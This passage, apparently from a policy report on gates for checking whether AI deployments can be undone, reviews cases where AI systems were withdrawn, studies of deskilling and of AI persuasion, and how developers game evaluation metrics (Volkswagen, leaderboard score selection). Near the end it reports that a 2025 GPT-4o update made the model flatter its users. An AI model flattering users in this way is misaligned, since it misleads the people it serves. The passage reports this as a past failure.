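It is still unclear whether the removal is complete. About eight months after the department blacklisted Anthropic, a spokesperson said it had stopped using the company's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. On 20 November a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", nor for the things that Anthropic refused to do, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This does not rule out other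 uses, or any exemptions that Davies may have granted. A gate could avoid such an argument by listing in advance the systems that must be free of the product before timing stops.

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o mattered to many people for reasons that had little to do with work. OpenAI released the model in May 2024 and first tried to retire it in August 2025. After an outcry, the company restored it for paying subscribers, then removed it from the ChatGPT app for good on 13 February 2026, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*, which relays reporting by Wired. Newer models were available, but many users found them colder. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed nearly 1,500 X posts from the time of the first attempt and found that over a third of the users treated the chatbot as more than a tool, and over a fifth called it a companion.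 A petition to keep the model attracted more than 20,000 signatures.

People who post about losing a chatbot are likely to be the ones most attached to it, so these figures don't show how ChatGPT's users felt in general. They also don't distinguish users who lost a benefit from users who were harmed. Someone who was lonely before GPT-4o, found comfort in it and is lonely again has lost a benefit, but someone who let friendships lapse while using it has been harmed, because they are worse off than before. Either way, the outcry seems to have made OpenAI reverse its decision. Users might have pressed just as hard if the company had been removing the model because of a safety flaw, so strong attachment can make a developer less likely to withdraw a model even when it is technically able to.

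Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023 is the only one of the four withdrawals with a proper comparison group. Its data protection authority blocked the service over privacy concerns on 1 April, four months after ChatGPT's launch, and lifted the ban late that month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared Italians with Austrians, French and Spaniards over four working days before the ban and four after it.

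They found no significant overall effect on how much the Italians produced. Their estimate makes it unlikely that a user's chance of producing something on a given day fell by more than about 4%. But Italians became less likely to close "issues", which are reports of bugs and other outstanding tasks, by 0.45 percentage points, or about a third of the average rate of 1.4%. Less experienced users, meaning those with newer accounts, were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and projects accepted more of the changes they proposed.

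Losing ChatGPT may therefore have helped those less experienced programmers. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that it had either given them faulty code whose errors they struggled to spot or distracted them. Yet some Italian developers complained online that they had lost an essential part of their daily routine. People can miss a tool that was slowing them down, so a gate shouldn't measure the harm of withdrawing a tool by asking users how much they would mind.

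The Italian result is nevertheless weak evidence that losing AI is harmless. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, was still available, as were the chatbots Claude and Bard. Searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, jumped after the ban, so some Italians probably kept using ChatGPT. The result also covers only a few working days without one chatbot, which people had had for four months, so it is little help in predicting the effect of losing every assistant after five years.

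An earlier version of the research, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported a much larger effect, with output falling by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovering. Output here meant the chance that users who listed an employer or other organisation would publish a new software release, which averaged only 2.4% a day. Broader measures of output showed no significant change. The 2024 paper replaces this version, so the 50% figure is not a sound basis for a threshold.

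### Why four cases do not make a trend

The table sets out the differences between the four withdrawals.

| Withdrawal | Time in use | Substitutes | Reason for removal | Evidence of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | 3 days | Older Claude models and other companies' models | Government security order | Complaints about the altered model after its return |
| Claude at the Pentagon, from March 2026 | About 8 months after a $200 million contract | No other company's models on classified systems at first | Dispute over permitted uses | Anonymous accounts of manual work, then official claims that the replacements were better |
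| GPT-4o, August 2025 and February 2026 | 15 months, then 21 months | Newer ChatGPT models | Developer's decision to retire it | Posts and a petition |
| ChatGPT in Italy, April 2023 | 4 months | Copilot, other chatbots and ways round the ban | Privacy ruling | No significant change in overall coding output |

The table can't show whether longer use makes a system more painful to remove, because the cases also differ in how easily people could replace the system. Fable had the shortest time in use and some of the easiest substitutes, while the Pentagon had months of use and nothing else certified for classified work. Either difference could explain why one removal went more smoothly than the other. GPT-4o doesn't separate the two explanations, because its users had been with it longest and had newer models available, but many of them didn't accept those as substitutes.

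The reason for a removal also affects how quickly people carry it out. One federal agency's chief information officer told Reuters that the agency would delay phasing out Claude because it expected the government and Anthropic to reach an agreement. Conflicting court rulings gave people another reason to wait. A judge in California ruled for Anthropic in August, an appeals court in Washington ruled against it in September, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) noted in November that the company was challenging the second decision. Staff would presumably have moved faster if they had believed that Claude was giving dangerous answers. Some of the slowness at the Pentagon may therefore reflect doubt about the order more than dependence on Claude.

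No one measured how useful the systems were separately from how much people missed them, either. To show that removing more useful systems causes greater loss, a researcher would need separate measures of benefit and loss. Using complaints as evidence for both would be circular. The outcomes in the table also aren't comparable, because petition signatures and closed GitHub issues have no common unit. These withdrawals are well known partly because people objected to them, whereas developers regularly retire old models that hardly anyone misses, without news coverage.

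A better test would remove the same system from similar hospital departments, in random order, after different lengths of use. That would separate the effect of time from the effect of substitutes, and planned drills could provide the data. Until then, the four cases are more useful for showing how losses arise than for predicting their size.

### A second supplier

The case of Lockheed Martin, a large American defence contractor, shows that useful AI need not be hard to give up. When the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, Lockheed said that it would look to other suppliers and expected "minimal impacts", because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models for any part of its work (KIOS, *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This is a forecast by a company with customers and investors to reassure, and Lockheed may have been using Claude very little. But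 the reasoning is sound, because if another model can take over, users keep most of the benefit and don't have to go back to the old way of working.

Michael, on the other side of the dispute, reached a similar view. He told reporters in September that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model regardless of the dispute, because the supplier might also have fallen behind its competitors. Ten smaller defence companies backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had also stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, which relays a CNBC report.

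A second supplier helps only if its product is ready to use. OpenAI announced a deal for classified military work within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. More than two weeks later, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take over a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). The new models still needed certification, and developers had to rebuild workflows they had designed around Claude. For the hospital network, a contract with another triage company would be little help if that company's software had never received a patient record from the network's computers. The developer could make switching easier by storing its scores and settings in a format that competitors can read, which would reduce the damage without making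 the product less useful.

The reason for the removal also determines which substitutes are left. The order against Fable 5 covered two models, so customers could fall back on another model from the same company. The Pentagon's order covered everything Anthropic made, so an older Claude was no help. If a regulator suspended all automated triage, or if both the hospital's suppliers had built their products on the same faulty model, having a second supplier wouldn't help, and the nurses would have to do the triage themselves.

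The earlier figures show what this means for the hospital. With no second supplier, every withdrawal costs 20 a year in damage, because the manual fallback retains only 60% of work that was worth 50. Now suppose that a second supplier is ready and can match at least the old standard of work, and that one withdrawal in four takes out both suppliers. Three times out of four there is no damage beyond a brief disruption, so the expected damage is

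0.25 × 20 = 5 a year

But the network may feel safe with two suppliers and stop rostering nurses for manual triage. If the fallback then retains only 20% of the earlier work, the damage from losing both suppliers is 40 a year, and the expected damage is 10. That is still half the expected damage with one supplier, but the worst case is twice as bad.

A gate based only on the loss of one supplier would not detect this. It should measure both the damage if this product disappears and the damage if all similar products disappear with it. Lockheed's statement covers only the first. A company could truthfully say that it depends on no single AI supplier even if nobody there could still do the work without AI.

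## Detecting lasting changes in skills and beliefs

If the hospital network switches off its triage system for a day, it will learn how long the queues get, but much less about whether two years of using the software have made its nurses worse at recognising a heart attack. The nurses might misjudge only one or two more patients than they used to, and nobody would notice.

The losses build slowly, and they tend to be small for each person and large only in total. Suppose doctors became one percentage point less likely to find a growth during a bowel examination. A doctor who does 300 examinations a year would miss growths in three more patients, which would look like bad luck. Over a million examinations, doctors would miss growths in 10,000 more patients.

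The developer can't see this in its own records, which cover what a nurse did with the software but not what she could do without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this the stock–formation gap. Usage records cover a whole deployment but mostly show people applying skills they already have. Controlled experiments can show whether people are gaining new skills, but only in small groups. The paper says that neither kind of evidence could settle whether AI is eroding skills on a large scale, and it doesn't claim that this is happening.

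Some of the people affected may not be users. FutureEd describes a draft study, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, which followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of private schools in Turkey. Alp Sungu, one of its researchers, thinks that teachers let AI produce homework and lesson plans with very little input of their own, and that the quality suffered. The developer's logs would contain the teachers' requests but nothing about the pupils.

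A comparison group is also hard to find. A department that had never adopted the software would show how much nurses' errors had risen for other reasons, such as staff turnover, but if the product succeeds, every department will soon have adopted it.

### Doctors, pupils and programmers without AI

Some of the best-known evidence of lost skill comes from four Polish clinics. In late 2021 they began using software that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The clinics were part of a trial that switched the software on for some days and off for others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those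 from the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%).

The 95% confidence interval for the fall, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, is 1.6 to 10.5 points. Differences in the patients' age and sex did not explain the fall. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, more than they found without it during the same period but no more than they had found before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues point out that trials of such software may therefore exaggerate its benefit, because they compare it with doctors whose unassisted work has already become worse from using it.

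However, the clinics' patients changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics see more people from their waiting lists, and they did almost twice as many examinations in the second period. Rates fell most at the two clinics where they had started highest, as one would expect if those clinics' autumn rates had been unusually high by chance. Doctors also found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

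The software stayed in use throughout, so the doctors may have just paid less attention on days without it, rather than forgotten anything. This matters for a reversibility gate because attention might recover within days of withdrawing the software, while a lost skill might not.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested doctors after taking AI software away and found no significant loss in polyp detection. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after using the software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after its removal.

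That 36.3% mostly reflects which doctors did the examinations, rather than a lasting gain. Three of the seven did only 56 examinations between them in the last phase, and all three had started with below-average rates. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, the gain almost disappeared. A hospital could also mistake a change in staffing for a lasting gain if its weaker nurses happened to be away during a test.

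Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss of skill was temporary and that such losses fade once the software is removed. This is plausible, but nobody measured the Norwegian doctors' unassisted work while they were using the software, so they may never have lost any skill. The paper also describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unassisted detection rates held up and the best doctors improved faster, but doctors might have improved over three years anyway. The evidence from medicine is still limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence about deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

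Pupils who rely on AI may never acquire the skill in the first place. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested this in high-school maths classes in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton, nearly 1,000 pupils took part. Some practised with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, some with a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their usual materials. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that the chatbot group solved 48% more practice problems than the pupils without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test taken without it. The tutor group solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as the pupils without AI.

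The same underlying model did harm in one design and little or none in another, so a gate has to test the finished product. Practice scores would have been a poor guide, since both AI groups did better than the control group while they had the tool. The experiment covers one subject and doesn't show whether the pupils who fell behind caught up later. FutureEd mentions a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, that has not been peer reviewed but also finds that AI leads students to skip the effort of learning.

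Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar problem among working programmers. They recruited 52 people who regularly programmed in Python but had never used Trio, a code library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks (the paper gives 17%), and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the group without AI had run into more errors of their own and had to fix them.

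Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. Two people who had it write the code and then asked it questions about the code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so better programmers may have asked better questions. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, also notes that the quiz covered ideas the programmers had used only minutes earlier. Both groups might have forgotten most of those ideas a month later.

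### How many cases a test needs

A hospital could test its own staff instead of relying on studies of other people, but small changes take a very large number of cases to detect. The power of a test is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The significance level is the probability of a false alarm if there is no effect. Researchers often aim for 80% power at a 5% significance level. To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of cases they need in each group is approximately

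n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, allowing for a change in either direction, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The square brackets contain the variation that chance alone produces. For the Polish fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, the formula gives

7.84 × 0.3772 ÷ 0.06² ≈ 820 cases in each group

For a fall of one point, to 27.4%, it gives

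7.84 × 0.4023 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 31,500 cases in each group

Detecting a fall one-sixth the size takes nearly 40 times as many cases, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference. With 795 and 648 cases, the Polish clinics had about a 75% chance of detecting a true 6-point fall and about a 7% chance of detecting a true 1-point fall.

By the same formula, the Norwegian trial's sample of just over 1,000 examinations by experienced doctors in each phase would have revealed a fall as large as the Polish one about nine times in ten, but a fall of 3 points only about one time in three. The less experienced doctors did fewer examinations, so a fall among them would have been even harder to detect. Pedersen and colleagues planned 688 examinations per phase for each group to detect a rise from 30% to 35%. By this formula, that takes about 1,370 per phase, which the trial reached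 only by pooling the two groups. The finding of "no significant loss" therefore rules out little beyond a very large loss among experienced doctors.

The triage system's threshold was a 1-percentage-point rise in the share of urgent patients whom nurses rate too low. To detect a rise from 8% to 9%, the network would need about 12,200 urgent patients before adoption and as many after withdrawal. A single department that sees 1,000 a month would take about a year to collect each group. Six such departments could collect each group in about two months, but only if all six had already adopted the system, and the gate is supposed to control that adoption.

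Even these numbers are too low, because the formula treats every patient as separate evidence. If one nurse sorts 40 of the patients and has a habit of underrating chest pain, her 40 ratings contain less information than single ratings from 40 different nurses. How much less depends on how far nurses differ from one another. If 2% of the variation in errors comes from differences between nurses, a trial that puts some nurses on the system and keeps others off it needs

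1 + 39 × 0.02 = 1.78 times as many cases

or nearly 22,000 in each group instead of 12,200. The network can do better by comparing each nurse with her own earlier work, as long as she still works there.

### Ideas and beliefs

Sometimes a change remains even though everyone performs normally after AI is withdrawn. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave 61 students creative tasks every day for a week, such as listing unusual uses for a household object. Half used ChatGPT on days 2 to 6. Everyone worked without it on day 7 and again about a month later.

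While they had ChatGPT, those students produced more novel and more useful ideas than the others. Without it, most of the advantage disappeared, and Liu and colleagues conclude that creativity went back to normal. Two of their eleven comparisons still slightly favoured the former ChatGPT users, but this is weak evidence of a lasting gain. However, the former users' ideas remained more alike. Liu and colleagues used a language model to score how similar the students' answers were, with a score of 1 for identical meaning. The two groups began at 0.35 and 0.36. A month after the experiment, the former ChatGPT users scored 0.39 and the others 0.33.

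A test that graded each student separately would have missed this, because no student had become less creative. But the result depends on a single task, finding uses for a sponge, and on about 30 students in each group. Each student's answers are used in many of the comparisons, so a few students with similar habits could have shifted the average. Later models may also behave differently. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) points out that earlier research tested particular models at one point in time, which left it unclear whether their sameness was temporary.

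A conversation with an AI system can also have a lasting effect on what people believe. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to explain why, then had GPT-4 Turbo argue against their reasons. A control group of believers talked to the model about something unrelated. Among people whose reasons the model challenged, belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

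*Science*, which published the paper, has since attached an expression of concern to it. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the authors had found inconsistencies in their dataset. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* attributes the problem partly to how they had applied their rules for screening participants. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026 and stand by both findings. The corrected data include complete answers from before and after the conversation for 2,044 people. But only the smaller of the two experiments included follow-ups, at 10 days and two months, so the evidence that the effect lasts comes from at most 748 people.

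Later experiments support the immediate effect. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people and found that most of them worked. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. The experiments used Google's Gemini models and began soon after the events, when few facts were available. The researchers concluded that a chatbot could counter even new theories, and that one conversation might make people less receptive to the next one.

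Political opinions seem to drift back further. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments in which about 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with language models. When the researchers contacted people again a month later, roughly two-fifths of the immediate shift remained. A developer who measured opinions only on the day of the conversation would therefore overstate the lasting effect by a factor of about 2.5. Detecting the smaller shift after a month would require about six times as many people, some of whom would no longer respond.

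Nobody knows how much of a chatbot's effect on people's beliefs lasts after years of daily conversations. People might get used to its arguments and discount them, or the small effects that remain after each conversation might add up. The immediate effect may also have grown as models have improved, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI systems can now persuade people better than skilled humans can.

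Beliefs could also outlast a system by spreading from person to person. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a language model learns beliefs from what people write, repeats them to its users, and then learns from what those users write next. Users who trust the model too much treat its answers as new evidence, even though those answers partly reflect their own opinions. In the paper's mathematical model, this loop and excessive trust can together leave a whole population confident in a false belief, which Qiu and colleagues call lock-in.

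Suppose, as a simplified example, that nurses believe a certain rash is harmless because of one bad study, which counts as one unit of evidence. The triage system picks up the belief from their notes and repeats it. The nurses count this as a second unit and now write with twice the confidence. The next version of the system learns from those notes and repeats the belief with the same confidence, so the nurses add two more units, which makes four. After another round they have eight, though nobody has learned anything new about the rash. Switching off the system would stop the loop, but the nurses would still be sure that the rash is harmless.

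Qiu and colleagues report partial support for this account. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the range of concepts narrowed around the release of new model versions. This doesn't show that people came to hold false beliefs, and people may also have begun using the new versions for different tasks. In the simulations, though, diversity falls before lock-in is complete, so a gate could treat such a fall as an early warning.

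### What a pilot can measure

The studies tested people after much shorter use than a real deployment would involve.

| People | Use of AI | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Up to 35 minutes | Straight afterwards |
| Turkish pupils | Practice sessions | A later test on the same topic |
| Students listing ideas | Five days | The next day and about a month later |
| Polish doctors | About three months | On days without the software, while it was still in use |
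| Norwegian doctors | 69 to 312 examinations each | After removal of the software |
| Conspiracy believers | One conversation | 10 days and two months later |

A developer could run short trials like these before release. For example, it could train some new nurses with the triage system and others without it, then remove the system and compare how the two groups rate the same recorded cases. Such a trial can show whether people learn less with the system, whether a different design helps, and whether the effect lasts beyond the first few weeks, but not how five years of use would affect an experienced nurse.

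Keeping the comparison group away from AI is hard. In an early trial by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it. In the next trial, 25% still did, despite explicit warnings. If a quarter of the comparison group behaves like the AI group, the measured difference shrinks to three-quarters of the true one, and the trial needs almost 1.8 times as many people. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by changing their recruitment platform and watching screen recordings, but a hospital would struggle to do the same for a year.

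Detecting slower effects requires a staggered rollout, in which departments adopt the system one after another, in random order. The departments still waiting serve as the comparison group. If a hospital network added one of six departments every three months, the first would have used the system for 15 months by the time the last adopted it. Flu seasons and staff shortages would affect both groups, so the network could separate their effects from those of the system.

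The network would still have to observe the nurses working without the system. Between months 6 and 9, three departments would have it and three would not, and each group would see 9,000 urgent patients. But if nurses in the departments with the system sorted patients by hand on only one shift in ten, the network would have 900 unassisted cases from those departments. That is enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 8% to about 11%, but not to 9%. Testing nurses on recorded cases would give a larger sample at less cost, although nurses who know they are being tested will probably concentrate harder than they would during a real night shift.

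Once the last department adopts the system, no comparison group remains. The network could keep one department without the system for several more years, if its staff and patients accepted that, or it could withdraw the system from departments in random order and test the nurses repeatedly afterwards. Repeated tests would distinguish skills that return within two weeks from permanent losses, which are a much bigger problem. Someone would also have to pay for the follow-up, and a developer that has just lost its customers has little reason to do so.

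Lasting changes are even harder to detect in users of consumer chatbots. Developers could offer a new feature to a random sample of users first and survey everyone a few months later. But the users who got it early would talk to the others and post text that the others read, so the two groups would grow more alike even if the feature was changing both.

### When a lasting change is a harm

Learning is hard to reverse too. If pupils still remembered their algebra a year after losing access to an AI tutor, the tutor would have left a residual effect. Its developer could fairly object to a gate that counted that effect against the tutor, because a ban on lasting effects would rule out most of education.

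A gate should therefore limit lasting harm rather than all lasting change. A residual effect is harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would have been without the system, on an outcome the gate's designers chose beforehand. By this test, people can be harmed even if their skills don't decline. For example, a trainee nurse may be as good after two years with the system as when she started, but two years of ordinary practice would probably have made her better.

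The same change can be harmful in one setting and beneficial in another. Students whose ideas have become more alike consider fewer possibilities when they brainstorm as a group. But a hospital wants two nurses who assess the same patient to reach the same answer, so a system that left the nurses more consistent might have helped them, provided they weren't consistently wrong.

Whether a lost skill is a harm depends on whether anyone will need it again. Few people mind that, because of pocket calculators, most adults can no longer work out a square root by hand. Losing the skill of triage matters more, because the nurses are the fallback if the system disappears. Shen and Tamkin argue that people also need the skill to catch the AI's mistakes, which is true even if nobody ever withdraws the system. The programmers who had used AI fell furthest behind the others on questions about catching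 mistakes.

Beliefs are the hardest case, because someone has to decide which ones are better. For the conspiracy theories, a release gate could count a lasting shift towards the evidence as a benefit, but an equally lasting shift would be a harm if a chatbot had talked people into a theory. Questions such as how high taxes should be have no agreed correct answer. A regulator that scored shifts on these questions by their direction would be deciding which opinions the public may acquire.

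It could instead measure how far opinions moved and whether the model's claims were true. Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A check on accuracy would therefore catch some of the worst cases without anyone having to decide which view on taxes is right. It would miss a model that changed people's minds by presenting only true facts that favoured one side.

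## How a deployment can pass on paper and still be hard to undo

The developer's incentives add to the measurement problems described so far. A developer can't sell its system until it passes the release gate, and it knows which figures count and which it can improve for less money. For the hospital network's triage system, a faster off switch might take a week of programming, whereas keeping nurses practised at triage costs somebody money every year, so the developer will probably start with the switch.

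### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law, as people now usually put it, is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Suppose that hospital software with a quick rollback also tends to leave hospitals with a strong fallback, because careful companies plan for both. Rollback time is then a fair guide to how strong the fallback is. Once a gate rewards quick rollback, careless companies will build it too, without necessarily planning a fallback, and rollback time will no longer be a good guide.

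*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cannot observe the true goal, G, and so permits anything whose measured score, M, reaches a threshold. A release gate works the same way. The paper lists four ways M and G can diverge.

In the regressional variant, M is G plus random error, so a regulator who selects for high scores also selects for lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Suppose hospital departments' true fallback capacity averages 75% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the random error in a single drill has the same standard deviation. If both follow a bell curve, a department that scores 85% has a true capacity of about 80% on average, because half of its 10-point lead over the average is luck. A regulator who knows both spreads can correct for this,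 but can't remove the error.

The extremal variant of Goodhart's law occurs when a relationship that holds over the usual range fails outside it. Cutting rollback time from two days to six hours probably helps a hospital, because it then has to find extra nurses for one shift instead of several. But if the nurses have forgotten how to triage, a cut from one minute to 35 seconds doesn't help them.

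In the causal variant, someone changes the score without changing what it is meant to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters test marks. A hospital would do something similar, though less blatantly, if it had its nurses practice the drill's cases the week before.

In the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, people with their own aims respond to the regulator's choice of measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. If a release gate gave credit for improving the fallback, a hospital could earn it by first letting its manual team decline and then rebuilding it.

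How much harm this does depends on how far the score can diverge from the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the strong form is more likely when very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal are not especially rare. In the hospital, the weak form would be a developer polishing a rollback manual that is already good enough. It would become the strong form if the hospital cancelled the nurses' practice shifts to make room for the polishing.

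### Cheating and ordinary optimisation

No reversibility gate has a track record yet, so the evidence on gaming comes from other tests. That evidence can show how people behave when a lot depends on a score, but not how often developers would game a reversibility gate.

Volkswagen deliberately cheated on emissions tests of its diesel cars. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company's engineers began work in 2006 on an engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides. When those involved realised that they could not both meet the limits and attract enough buyers, they used software that recognised the official laboratory test's published driving cycles. The cars met the limits during tests, but on the road the software cut back the emission controls and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.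 Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the United States.

Around 2012, parts in Volkswagen's cars began to fail, and engineers suspected that running in test mode was straining the exhaust system. They refined the software to recognise tests more reliably, partly from the angle of the steering wheel, and installed it in existing cars as an update. Volkswagen told regulators and customers that the update was meant to improve durability and emissions. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements showing that road emissions were far worse than the laboratory results, and Volkswagen gave regulators misleading answers for more than 18 months afterwards. In 2017, its general counsel told the court that the company was pleading guilty to all three counts "because it is guilty on all three counts" (Fortune, 2017).

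A triage developer could cheat in a similar way if it knew the date of a withdrawal drill. It could have the software rank everyone in the waiting room a minute before the switch-off, so that the nurses began with a sorted queue. The nurses would look quicker in the drill than in a real failure, and the hospital might never find out why.

Scores can mislead without any such trick. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Even if every vote was genuine, each score contains some random error, so the highest of several scores is too high on average.

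Singh and colleagues entered the same model on the leaderboard twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two versions of a larger model, both good candidates for release, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

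LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the gap between them was noise. It estimated that a company would gain only about 11 points from 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and that even this gain would fade as new votes came in. It also said any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, under a policy it had published in March 2024. But it promised to mark some scores as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. The software developer Simon Willison had complained that the site's first reply skipped what he considered the most interesting point, that companies could pick their best score and quietly drop the rest.

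The two sides disagree more about the size of the advantage than about how it arises. If identical models can differ by 17 points through noise, a company can benefit from that noise by entering several versions. LMArena's best defence is that new votes even out the luck, but this would not help much at a release gate. A hospital can't carry out thousands of extra withdrawals the way a website collects votes, and it has to decide before most of the evidence from real use exists.

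Llama 4 also shows how a company can test one version of a model and release another. Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks* relays a TechCrunch report that the leaderboard version of one Llama 4 model differed from the version developers could get. It also notes that a Meta executive, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a rumour about the results. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He was leaving to start his own company, and had said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama.

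Unlike deception, ordinary optimisation doesn't require anyone to know that a result is false and hide it. One team at the triage company speeds up the rollback, another writes an excellent manual, and a salesman suggests running the pilot in the department with the keenest manager. Together they could produce a score from which a regulator would learn little about the other five departments. Prosecution may deter another company from cheating as Volkswagen did, but it won't deter people who have broken no rule. These people have no reason to hide what they did, though, so a careful reader of the application can often spot the problem.

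### Designs that look easier to undo than they are

A developer can record a short withdrawal time by measuring only its own equipment. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers, and reversed it after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the update had crashed more than eight million devices, Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reported. Many could not stay running long enough to receive the fix, so their owners had to repair them with a workaround. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) listed the steps and assured customers that the company was operating normally and its own platform was unaffected. Its *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) credits customers and partners with bringing many systems back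 within hours, but it took until 29 July, ten days after the rollback, for about 99% of the sensors to be online.

Both 78 minutes and ten days are accurate, but a gate that accepted the shorter time would reveal almost nothing about the customers. The triage system's developer might similarly report the time when its servers stopped sending scores, even though the bed-management software was still waiting for them. One sign of this problem is that the measurement ends at an event in the developer's own logs, so the company could produce the result without contacting any hospital.

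A developer can also measure too early. In the second month, nearly every nurse would still be practised at triage, so the developer could run a drill and truthfully report a pass. It might not mean to mislead anyone, since pilots are usually short. OpenAI made a related mistake in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users. In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A regulator can check who took part in the drill. If every nurse had learned to triage before the software arrived, the result is weak evidence about a department where half of them learned with it.

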